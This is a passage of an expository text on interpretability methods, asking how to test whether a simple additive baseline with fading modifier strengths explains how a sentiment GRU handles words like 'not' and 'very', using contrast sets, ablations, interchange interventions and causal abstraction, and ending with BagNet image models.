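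Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that researchers usually draw the test set from the same source as the training set. Both sets then have the same gaps, so a simple rule can score well without the ability the task was supposed to measure. Negation is a good example. Research cited in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) found that about a quarter of English sentences contain negation. Yet the standard test collections for language understanding contain few negations, and removing them often leaves the correct answer unchanged.

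The remedy is to use the hypothesis to choose inputs that would show if it were wrong. For the modifier rule, these are phrases where the augmented baseline's prediction differs from those of other plausible rules.

### Predictions that hold for any fitted values

In the simplest augmented baseline, a word with weight β contributes β · (1 + g), where g is the sum of the fading strengths of all earlier modifiers. It is better to test relations that this equation implies for all values of α and τ than to train the baseline and compare its logit for "not very good" with the GRU's. A mismatch between the two logits might only mean that training had found poor values for α or τ.

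A researcher can isolate the effect of one word in a phrase by replacing it with a neutral word and subtracting the new phrase's logit from the original's. For "good" in "not very good", the baseline's result is exactly β · (1 + g) if the neutral word has a weight of zero. The same subtraction works for the GRU.

The GRU's starting state acts like "extremely", so the phrase should come after a stretch of neutral text. The GRU also gives temporary extra emphasis to the most recent words, so about 50 neutral words should follow the phrase. Without this padding, an effect of the phrase's position might look like an effect of "not".

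| Construction | Example | Baseline's prediction | What a different response from the GRU would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negator at growing distances | "not good", "not the good", "not the the good" | Each added word shrinks the effect of "not" by the same factor | Several decay rates, or a scope that ends abruptly |
| Two negators | "never not good" | "Never" lowers the effect of "good" as much as it would without "not" | One negator changes what the other does |
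| An intensifier inside a negation | "not very good" | "Very" raises the effect of "good" as much as it would without "not" | The GRU treats "not very" as a unit |
| A clause turned by "but" | "not good but the staff were friendly" | "Not" weakens "friendly" as much after "but" as after "and" | "But" cancels an earlier modifier |
| A modifier after its target | "good it was not" | "Not" shifts the score equally after "good" and after "bad" | The hidden state keeps recent words in a form that "not" can still change |

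**Distance.** The factor in the first row is exp(−1/τ), which is 0.69 for the time constant of 2.7 words measured for "not" in the GRU. But the GRU's traces fade along two components, whose average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words correspond to factors of 0.68 and 0.79. If "not" pushes the state along both components, the factor should rise with distance from "not" as the faster component fades. This rise would contradict the baseline's use of a single filter per modifier, but it would support the description of the GRU that inspired the baseline. The effect of a negator like the toy language's would end abruptly rather than decay gradually.

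**Several modifiers.** The baseline adds the effects of modifiers, which ties together four measurements of the effect of "good":

effect in "not very good" − effect in "not the good" = effect in "the very good" − effect in "the the good"

With the made-up strengths from the earlier examples, both sides equal 0.61. Most readers would consider "not very good" about as bad as "not good", so a GRU whose output matches their interpretation should give a left side close to zero. The baseline can do that only if "very" also stops acting as an intensifier when "not" is absent. For "never not good", the two models' outputs would differ in direction, because the baseline's negators reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

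There is indirect evidence that a GRU can break this additive rule. The toy language of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo allowed "not extremely good", which is worth −2 if the negator reverses the doubled value. In the baseline's equation, "not" needs a strength of −2 to turn +1 into −1, and "extremely" needs a strength of +1 to turn +1 into +2, so the phrase would be worth 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The toy GRU tracked the totals of long texts correctly, so it must have combined the two modifiers in some other way. There is no such evidence for double negation, because the researchers kept any second "not" at least four words from the first to avoid overly complex effects.

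Testing "but" could reveal a mechanism that the search for modifiers could not detect. The search tested each word with no modifier active, so a word that only cancels an earlier "not" would have had no effect. If "but" is on the list of modifiers anyway, with its own filter, it will also alter "friendly" in phrases without "not". The researcher can account for this with the same kind of four-way comparison.

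**Modifiers after their target.** In the baseline, "not" can't modify an earlier "good", but in a GRU it might, because a later "not" could conceivably change the extra emphasis on a recent word while that emphasis lasts. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expected to find backward-acting modifiers in networks that also read from right to left. They gave the example of "-less", which suppresses the stem before it, as in "soulless".

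### What the published probes can separate

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested all four of their networks on "awesome" and "awful", each alone, after "extremely" and after "not". The GRU, LSTM and UGRNN adjusted their outputs to the modifiers in similar ways, while the vanilla RNN barely adjusted its output.

Six probe phrases revealed a difference in kind between the LSTM and the vanilla RNN, although the LSTM is only about two points more accurate on Yelp. The probes are less useful for judging the augmented baseline, because each contains at most one modifier, directly before its target. A rule that multiplies, a rule that adds and a table of phrase weights could all get these phrases right. The results therefore show that the gated networks respond to modifiers, but not that the baseline's equation describes how they do so.

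### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

A simple model can closely match a network on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found this in small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions by comparing a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues simplified this comparison and left the rest of the network unchanged, so their simplified models are much more similar to the original than an augmented baseline is to a GRU.

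Their first task was an artificial language of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. After "([]{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences and tested whether the networks could pick the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The networks had perfect accuracy on new sequences that followed a familiar pattern of opening and closing, nearly perfect accuracy on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting.

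Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways:

- they kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most
- they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster
- they gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position, which they call one-hot attention

The directions and clusters were fitted to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention requires no data. With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. It diverged considerably on unfamiliar patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. A version with eight directions failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels that the original handled correctly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

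On unfamiliar sequences, the simplified models tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. This is probably because the strongest directions encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but carried less information about the exact depth. The odd-or-even information was enough for the easier familiar sequences.

One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In some of those cases, the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but spread too much over others. A researcher who relied on one-hot attention would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

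Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the simplified model's prediction matched the original's, among characters that the original predicted correctly. The predictions matched consistently more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest drop came from simplifying one head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the function. With 16 of this head's 64 directions left, predictions on repeated words matched 75% of the time for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

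There was no clear gap between the simplified and original models on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket to close. In a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified models matched the originals as well as before on new combinations with the verb "jump" and slightly less well on longer sequences.

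These results come from small transformers, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. But the cause they suggest could easily apply to the GRU. A method that keeps the strongest directions may drop weaker ones that matter only for unusual inputs. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also chose their modifier subspace by how much the hidden state varies. They used single modifiers, so they could easily have missed any direction that matters only for combinations such as "not very".

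### Reviews edited to reverse the label

Real reviews can also be edited to provide diagnostic inputs. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned a negative review into a positive one by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The test set has 488 reviews, each in its original and edited versions. The table shows the accuracy of models trained only on original reviews.

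| Model | Original, 1,700 training reviews | Revised | Original, 19,000 training reviews | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 74.9% | 47.3% | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 79.3% | 55.7% | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors (ELMo) | 81.9% | 66.7% | 86.5% | 64.3% |
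| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

With the larger training set, the support vector machine beats the first LSTM by 1.5 points on the original reviews and trails it by 7.1 points on the revised ones. With 488 reviews, the 1.5-point difference is well within the noise, but the 7.1-point difference probably isn't. The original reviews alone would give no sign that the network had learned something more reliable.

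The lack of word order explains little of the word-count models' failure. Kaushik and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model on the 1,700 original reviews together with their revised versions. These models still had no information about word order, but the support vector machine scored 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on revised ones, and naive Bayes scored 86.1% and 91.2%.

Training on both the original and revised reviews changed the models' weights. In the original reviews, "romantic" tends to appear with praise and "horror" with complaints, so linear models trained only on those reviews gave such words weight as evidence of sentiment. The workers left these words in place when they reversed a review's sentiment, so training on both versions removed the association. Accuracy also improved on other data. Naive Bayes scored 77.5% on Yelp when trained on 3,400 original IMDB reviews,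 and 89.6% when half of the 3,400 were revised versions.

Kaushik and colleagues considered whether models might recognise the revised reviews and treat them differently. BERT might, since it could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But this can't explain why the linear word-count models improved, because they apply the same weights to every review.

The full set of revisions is too broad to test the modifier rule, because the workers also changed ratings, suggested sarcasm and inserted whole phrases. A researcher should select the pairs in which only a modifier changed, as when one worker weakened "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing". The plain count model, the augmented baseline and the GRU could then be trained on the same reviews and compared by how much each edit changes their logits.

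Gardner and colleagues had researchers who knew each dataset well edit its test examples. They call the edited versions of an example its contrast set. On the 488 contrast sets for IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits had not made the reviews harder to understand.

BERT classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases and made at least one error in the other 22.2%. If its 93.8% accuracy on the original reviews also holds for the ones that the researchers edited, its error rates on the two versions add up to 22.0%. Almost every failure must then involve only one wrong answer. Since the versions have opposite labels, in nearly every failure BERT gave both the same label.

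Measures that score related inputs together can also detect changes that barely show in ordinary accuracy. Rezaei and Blanco used CondaQA, which asks questions about passages containing negation. Each passage comes with versions that reword the negation, change what it applies to, or remove it. They further trained BERT-large to judge whether a sentence follows from the one before or has had a negation added or removed. Its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.9%, while the share of questions it answered correctly for every version of a passage rose from 3.6% to 11.1%. BERT-large is small by current standards, and Rezaei and Blanco accept that larger models may handle negation better.

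### Phrases that no customer would write

One objection to diagnostic phrases is that the GRU was trained on restaurant reviews, so its response to a strange phrase like "not the the good" may reveal little about how it processes normal text. Gardner and colleagues similarly think that contrast sets should contain the same phenomena as the original test set and not introduce new challenges.

How much a mismatch matters depends first on what the researcher has claimed. If the claim is that the GRU computes the baseline's equation, any clear mismatch is evidence against it. If the claim is only that the equation describes how the GRU handles modifiers in Yelp reviews, a mismatch is evidence against it only when the phrase occurs in such reviews. "Not very good" must be common in half a million reviews, so the GRU had many chances to learn a response to it during training. A mismatch on that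 phrase would count against the hypothesis even if it barely affected accuracy. "Never not good" is probably rare, and a mismatch on it would mainly limit the range of inputs the rule covers.

A mismatch shouldn't be dismissed just because the input is rare. The researcher can place "never not good" in many real reviews and repeat the test on several GRUs trained from different random weights. If the responses vary widely with the surrounding text or from one GRU to another, training hasn't determined how a GRU responds to the phrase, and no general rule could predict the responses. If the GRUs all respond the same way and the baseline doesn't, they share a systematic behaviour that the baseline's rule leaves out. Friedman and colleagues took a related precaution by choosing new inputs on which they could expect the original networks to generalise at least partly.

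She can also avoid artificial text by searching the test set for the reviews on which the logits of the plain count and the augmented baseline differ most. She should choose these reviews without looking at the GRU's outputs, and then check which of the two simple models the GRU's logits are closer to. This works for negators at various distances and for "not very good", but even 40,000 reviews may contain too few double negations for her to conclude much about them.

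If the baseline fails on a common construction, it makes sense to change the rule, for example by letting "not" multiply the effect of "very" instead of adding to it. The phrases that led to the change can't count as evidence for the new rule, so it needs to be tested on new phrases, preferably with modifiers and target words that played no part in the revision.

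## Checking the network's internals directly

Two models can give the same output for every input and still compute it by different steps. For example, both might score text in a simplified language where "good" counts +1, "bad" counts −1, and "not" reverses the sign of only the next word.

Program A keeps one running total and a flag. "Not" turns the flag on. If the flag is on when the next word arrives, the program subtracts that word's value instead of adding it, then turns the flag off.

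Program B has the same flag but keeps two totals. A word that follows "not" goes into the second total, and every other word goes into the first. At the end, the program subtracts the second total from the first.

| Word just read | Program A: total | Program B: first total | Program B: second total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "not" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "bad" | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Final score | 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | |

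The two programs give every text the same score, so no diagnostic phrase can tell them apart, but their internal states can differ. Program A is in the same state after "good not bad" as after "good good", while program B is in a different state after each. For "good not bad", setting B's second total to zero just before the end of the run lowers the score from 2 to 1. In a longer text, the same change would cancel the contribution of every negated word at once, and program A has no number that could be set to zero to get this effect.

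The GRU looks more like program A. Within five to ten steps after a modifier, its hidden state returns to the line attractor, where a single number gives its position. But the hidden state could still carry a second total in a direction along which it varies little, so this evidence is only suggestive. To test for a second total, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the effect.

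### Refitted and extracted models

The augmented baseline is a refitted model because its parameters were learned from labelled reviews. An extracted model's parameters come from the network itself, for example from its Jacobians at a fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried both kinds of linear model in 2019 and got very different results.

For the extracted model, the researchers took the LSTM's hidden state at each word, found the nearest fixed point, and used the linear approximation there to predict the next state. The prediction missed by about 10% of the length of the true state vector. Each prediction started from the LSTM's own state, so errors could not build up. When they ran the linear system on its own predictions, the errors accumulated and its path drifted away from the LSTM's. The linear system's classification accuracy was "much worse", though they give no figure.

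A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The paper doesn't describe this model further, and its bag-of-words model trailed the LSTM by just 1.7 points on Yelp, so the 3% may be a rough figure.

Small errors in an extracted model can compound into large ones over a whole review. The LSTM's most durable direction keeps 99.9% of its content at each step, so the opening word still has 84% of its effect after 175 words. If the linear approximation kept 99% per step instead, an error of less than one percentage point, only 17% would be left. Training would correct this error in a refitted model, because forgetting the start of a review lowers accuracy, but an extracted model gets no such correction.

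Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the extracted model failed because of approximation errors, not because linear models are too weak for the task. The refitted model supports this, since it is linear and comes close to the LSTM's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the LSTM itself is nearly linear. The extracted model does test this, and its results show that a linear approximation of the LSTM is fairly accurate for one word but not for a whole review.

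Even so, the failure doesn't refute the line attractor, because a correct account could fail the same way if its numbers were slightly wrong. A more informative test would reset the linear system to the LSTM's true state every 5, 10 or 50 words and record how quickly the error grows. If the error jumped after words like "not" and "very", the linear system would be failing to capture modifiers in particular. If it grew steadily, imprecise numbers would be the more likely cause.

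The modifier rule needs the same kind of test. The bilinear formula's 98% fit is also a one-step measure, because it covers the GRU's sensitivity immediately after a modifier. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report whole-review accuracies only for the refitted baselines.

### Removing parts of the GRU

To test whether the GRU depends on its modifier subspace, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran the trained network and deleted the hidden state's component in that subspace after every word. They used three directions for the subspace in this experiment instead of two. They expected the deletion to disrupt how the network handles context but not how it counts valence.

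On short probe reviews, deleting the directions thought to carry modifier effects made the network's outputs for "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" nearly the same, but the network still added up valence. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by roughly 4 points, about as much as it does when the words are in random order. Deleting three random directions had a negligible effect.

The random control is a weak test. The GRU has at least 194 hidden units, since the researchers mention a direction numbered 194, so three random directions contain on average at most about 1.5% of a vector's squared length. Deleting them hardly changes the hidden state and would probably do little harm whatever the modifier subspace does. A tougher control would delete three other directions in which the state varies as much as it does in the modifier subspace. The probe reviews are better evidence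 that the damage is specific, because a network with general damage would also do worse on plain "awesome".

Two smaller experiments tested the extra emphasis on the beginning and end of a review. In one, the researchers removed the modifier component from the GRU's starting state only. In the other, they left the network unchanged and added 50 padding tokens to the end of each review, so that the temporary extra effect of the last words had time to fade.

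| Change | Loss on test reviews | Loss on training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier subspace deleted after every word | about 4 points | not reported |
| Modifier component removed from the starting state | 0.17 points (68 reviews) | 0.23 points (1,150 reviews) |
| 50 padding tokens after the review | 0.05 points (20 reviews) | 0.20 points (1,000 reviews) |

The padding result is too small to be strong evidence. A net loss of 20 reviews would be statistically significant only if padding changed the outcome for fewer than about 100 reviews. The loss in percentage points is four times as large on the training reviews, so much of the benefit of emphasising the last words may be specific to the reviews the GRU was trained on.

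Padding also doesn't show which part of the network is responsible, so the researchers deleted the two directions they suspected, with time constants of about 7 and 20 words, and fed the GRU "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful". The temporary extra effect of these words shrank or disappeared.

### Why the loss is larger than the gap

Deleting the GRU's modifier subspace lowers its accuracy on the test reviews to roughly 92%. The intact GRU is more accurate than the bag-of-words model, but after the deletion it is less accurate, as it also is on shuffled reviews.

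The likely reason is that the rest of the GRU was trained with the subspace in place, while the bag-of-words model learned all its weights without context. The bag-of-words model can give "zero" a strongly negative weight, because people write it mostly in complaints such as "zero stars". Such a weight is less necessary in the GRU, since "zero" can act through its effect on "stars". Deleting the subspace removes that effect without giving "zero" a negative weight to compensate.

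A trained network can depend on a part more than the task requires that part's function. To find out how much the task requires the function, a researcher has to train a model that lacks it from the start, such as the bag-of-words model.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted song immediately, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that were otherwise working normally. Deleting the modifier subspace in a trained GRU resembles this sudden silencing. If the GRU could train for longer after the deletion, it would probably recover at least part of its lost performance by adjusting its word weights.

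The performance loss from removing part of a trained network can understate the part's normal contribution as well as exaggerate it. Hu and colleagues cite work on transformers in which later components partly compensated for an ablated one, by amounts that varied with the input. The size of the loss, even when it is zero, therefore doesn't directly measure how much the part normally contributes.

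The two 4-point losses may be similar by coincidence, because shuffling and deletion each have an effect that the other doesn't. Shuffling creates misleading phrases, and deletion leaves the network with weights that no longer suit it. Running the GRU on shuffled reviews with its modifier subspace deleted would settle this. If the subspace accounts for nearly all of the GRU's sensitivity to word order, shuffling should then cause almost no further loss.

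The method of deletion also matters, because removing a component sets it to zero, which may not be its normal value when no modifier is active. The researchers made the modifier subspace perpendicular to the line attractor, so moving along the line doesn't change the component, but its constant value there could still be nonzero. Setting the component to that value, or to values taken from other reviews, would be a useful check. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons in language models and replacing their activity with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

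### From dependence to function

Hu and colleagues warn that showing that part of a network is causally relevant doesn't show what that part does. Their scheme has five questions, and they caution that every answer depends on how researchers measure. The GRU results provide better answers to some of these questions than to others.

| Question | Evidence from the GRU |
|---|---|
| Is this the right kind of object to explain the behaviour? | Two directions of the hidden state summarise most modifier effects, but weaker directions may also matter |
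| Does the network use the information? | Deleting the subspace costs about 4 points |
| What does the part do? | Barcodes describe its effect on the next word, but deletion alone can't confirm the rule |
| How do the parts depend on each other? | The researchers report no separate deletions of the fast and slow components |
| What stays the same in other conditions or networks? | The LSTM and UGRNN gave very similar results |

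For the fourth question, Hu and colleagues point to an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning region in one half of the brain, its activity pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced both halves, it didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Each half could evidently restore the other. A researcher could similarly delete the GRU's fast component, then its slow component, then both. If performance drops only slightly after each single deletion but by 4 points after the double deletion, each component can compensate for the loss of the other. If the drop from the double deletion equals the sum of the single drops, the two components probably do separate work.

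The third question is harder because several accounts of the modifier subspace predict the same result from deleting it. The subspace might hold a strength that fades with time, as in the augmented baseline, or a record of the last few words, which the GRU uses to look up phrases such as "not good". In either case, deleting the subspace would stop the GRU from handling "not good". To tell these two accounts apart, a researcher has to put something into the subspace and predict the result.

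### Swapping states between texts

An interchange intervention tests the network's internals using two texts, usually called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on both, copies part of its internal state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. She then makes the matching swap in the simple model and compares how the two models' outputs change. She repeats this for many pairs of texts.

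In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran about seven million of these swaps in BERT to test whether it followed a short algorithm for negation. It did so on every pair within four groups of examples, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples. That is far more than chance would produce. They didn't search all locations or all possible groups, so a larger group could exist.

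In the GRU, a modifier's trace is spread over many hidden units, so copying a few units would not be enough. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version of the method, the distributed interchange intervention, for variables that are spread out in this way. For "not good", the test could go as follows:

1. Run the GRU on "the food was not" and record the hidden state's coordinates in the modifier subspace.
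2. Run it on "the food was the", replace the same coordinates with the recorded ones, and leave the rest of the state alone.
3. Give it "good" and measure the effect of that word as in the diagnostic phrases, by substituting a neutral word and letting temporary effects fade.

In the augmented baseline, the matching swap copies the current strength of all modifiers. The table uses the made-up values from earlier, in which "good" has a weight of +1 and "not" has a strength of −1.56 one word later.

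| Base text | Source text | What the researcher copies | Predicted effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the food was the" | "the food was not" | Modifier coordinates | −0.56 instead of +1 |
| "the food was not" | "the food was the" | Modifier coordinates | +1 instead of −0.56 |
| "the food was the" | "the food was very" | Modifier coordinates | +1.61 instead of +1 |
| "the food was the" | "the awful food was not" | Position along the line | +1, unchanged, though the total score falls |

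The last row tests whether the running score and the modifiers are separate. If copying the position along the line also made "good" count against the restaurant, the line would contain some information about "not", and the simple model's division of the hidden state would be wrong.

Partial swaps can show whether the network stores a modifier strength that fades or a record of recent words. If the researcher moves the modifier coordinates halfway towards their values after "not", the baseline predicts an effect of 1 − 0.78 = +0.22 for "good". A lookup of stored phrases gives no reason to expect exactly that value, because no stored phrase corresponds to a half-strength "not". She should also delay "good" by several neutral words after the swap, to check that the copied effect fades as quickly as the effect of a real "not".

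*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) counts a swap as successful if the network and the high-level model produce the same result. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed. For reviews, the comparison should again use changes in the logit, because matching predicted classes would be too lenient a test.

### What it takes to implement a rule

The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it takes for any system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm. Its central condition is

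τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states between the two models, and the map ω translates interventions. The condition must hold for every intervention in the chosen set. For the GRU, that set would include swaps between many texts, at many distances from the modifier, not just the four in the table.

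How strict the condition is depends on which maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with two small circuits that receive four binary inputs. The first circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, checks whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and then compares the two answers. In the second, one inner variable records whether inputs 1 and 2 match, and the other holds the final answer, which the output copies. A reversible recoding turns the second circuit into the first, because the final answer and the result for inputs 1 and 2 together determine whether inputs 3 and 4 match. The second circuit therefore counts as checking inputs 3 and 4 only if such a recoding is allowed.

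Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so no information is lost. The map can then perform computations that the network doesn't. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, even though these models can't do the task.

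Requiring the maps to be linear avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes networks store information linearly, which may be false. They also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map is itself evidence.

The proposed test for "not good" is partly protected against this because its map is linear and its modifier subspace comes from an earlier analysis of the Jacobians, not from a search for directions that make the swaps succeed. The researcher should still run the full procedure, including the search for modifiers, on an untrained GRU. If the untrained network also passes, passing is not evidence that training produced the mechanism.

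### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass even strict tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The smallest version of the negation problem has the same structure, because among the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", the negative ones contain exactly one of "not" and "bad".

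A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could look for "bad" without "not" and for "not" without "bad", and call the review negative if it finds either. Or it could check whether at least one of the words is present and whether both are, and call the review negative if only the first check succeeds. Both methods always give the same answers but produce different intermediate results.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR. They first looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as sets of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for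 both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

One reason for caution is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Reviews offer many more chances, because a rule for "not" has to work for thousands of following words and at several distances. Consistent with this, networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations per function, at least up to four functions.

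The problem also occurs beyond toy tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that explanations are also not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It would therefore make sense to report the GRU's swap results separately for clear reviews and for those near the decision boundary.

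### Replies to the problem

One reply is that an explanation used to predict or control a network doesn't have to be unique, as long as it does this well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. Either account of XOR is good enough for someone who only wants a better word-count model. A researcher who wants to edit the GRU so that "not" has less effect needs an account that correctly predicts the results of her edits, but if two accounts predict the same results for every edit, she can use either.

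This reply is convincing for engineering, but less so for the claim that the GRU computes the modifier rule. That claim is about which intermediate results exist inside the network, and two incompatible answers can't both be right, even if both are useful. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites one such disagreement, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third judged both partly correct.

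In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also question why an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different one just because it involves one more node. They see more promise in stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. For the GRU, this would mean also explaining the weaker directions outside the modifier plane, or showing that they don't affect how the network handles modifiers.

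They also suggest that some of the ambiguity may be permanent. Physicists, for example, use two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, without deciding between them, even though the two posit different underlying quantities, because their predictions are identical.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying what it is. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a network's hidden states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks count as equivalent.

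Researchers tested whether hidden states can be used to identify the algorithm a network uses. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers had an accuracy above 96%, so the researchers could not tell the algorithms apart by accuracy, but they could by comparing hidden states. On a similarity scale where 1 means equivalent, networks with the same algorithm scored high. The different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

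The researchers wrote these networks' algorithms by hand, which makes the task easier than comparing networks that have learned their own. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and this has to be found through ablations, with all their difficulties.

Comparing hidden states could still be useful for the GRU. The augmented baseline can process one word at a time, keeping a running total and a fading strength for each modifier, so a researcher could build it as a small recurrent network. She could then test whether the trained GRU's hidden states resemble that network's as closely as they resemble those of the GRU's own variants. She would also need a comparison network that reaches similar accuracy by storing recent words and looking up phrases. If the GRU resembled both networks equally, the method would be too coarse to decide between the two rules, and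 she would have to rely on the partial swaps.

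## The same test applied to image and language models

Reviews are an easy case, because a plain word count classifies most of them correctly. Researchers have also compared simple models with networks that recognise objects in photographs and with transformers that predict text.

### Adding up evidence from image patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, an image classifier analogous to a bag-of-words model. It treats an image as a collection of small square patches and ignores how they are arranged. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

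BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the filters that cover a 3×3 neighbourhood with filters that cover a single position, so that no feature in the last layer depends on more than one small patch. The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns those into a score for every class. The image's logit for a class is the average score of its patches:

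logit(class) = average over all patches of score(patch, class)

With patches of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of the images. This top-5 accuracy was 80.5% with 17×17-pixel patches, about the same as that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Older classifiers that counted visual features had reached at most 75%.

Some of the evidence BagNet uses has little to do with an object's shape. It often identifies the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

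### Comparisons beyond accuracy

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet's behaviour with that of ordinary networks, because BagNet's accuracy doesn't show how those networks recognise objects. BagNet's logits correlated with those of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, at 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. They treat this correlation only as a first hint, since any two accurate classifiers will have correlated logits.

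A more direct test uses the fact that BagNet is additive. If someone hides several patches that are far enough apart, the total loss of evidence must equal the sum of the losses from hiding each patch alone:

logit(x) − logit(x with all hidden) = Σᵢ [logit(x) − logit(x with patch i hidden)]

Brendel and Bethge hid about a quarter of each image in this way and correlated the two sides of the equation for several standard networks. VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions. The test can miss some interactions because correlation ignores scale. If the loss from hiding the patches together were always twice the sum of the separate losses, the correlation would still be perfect.

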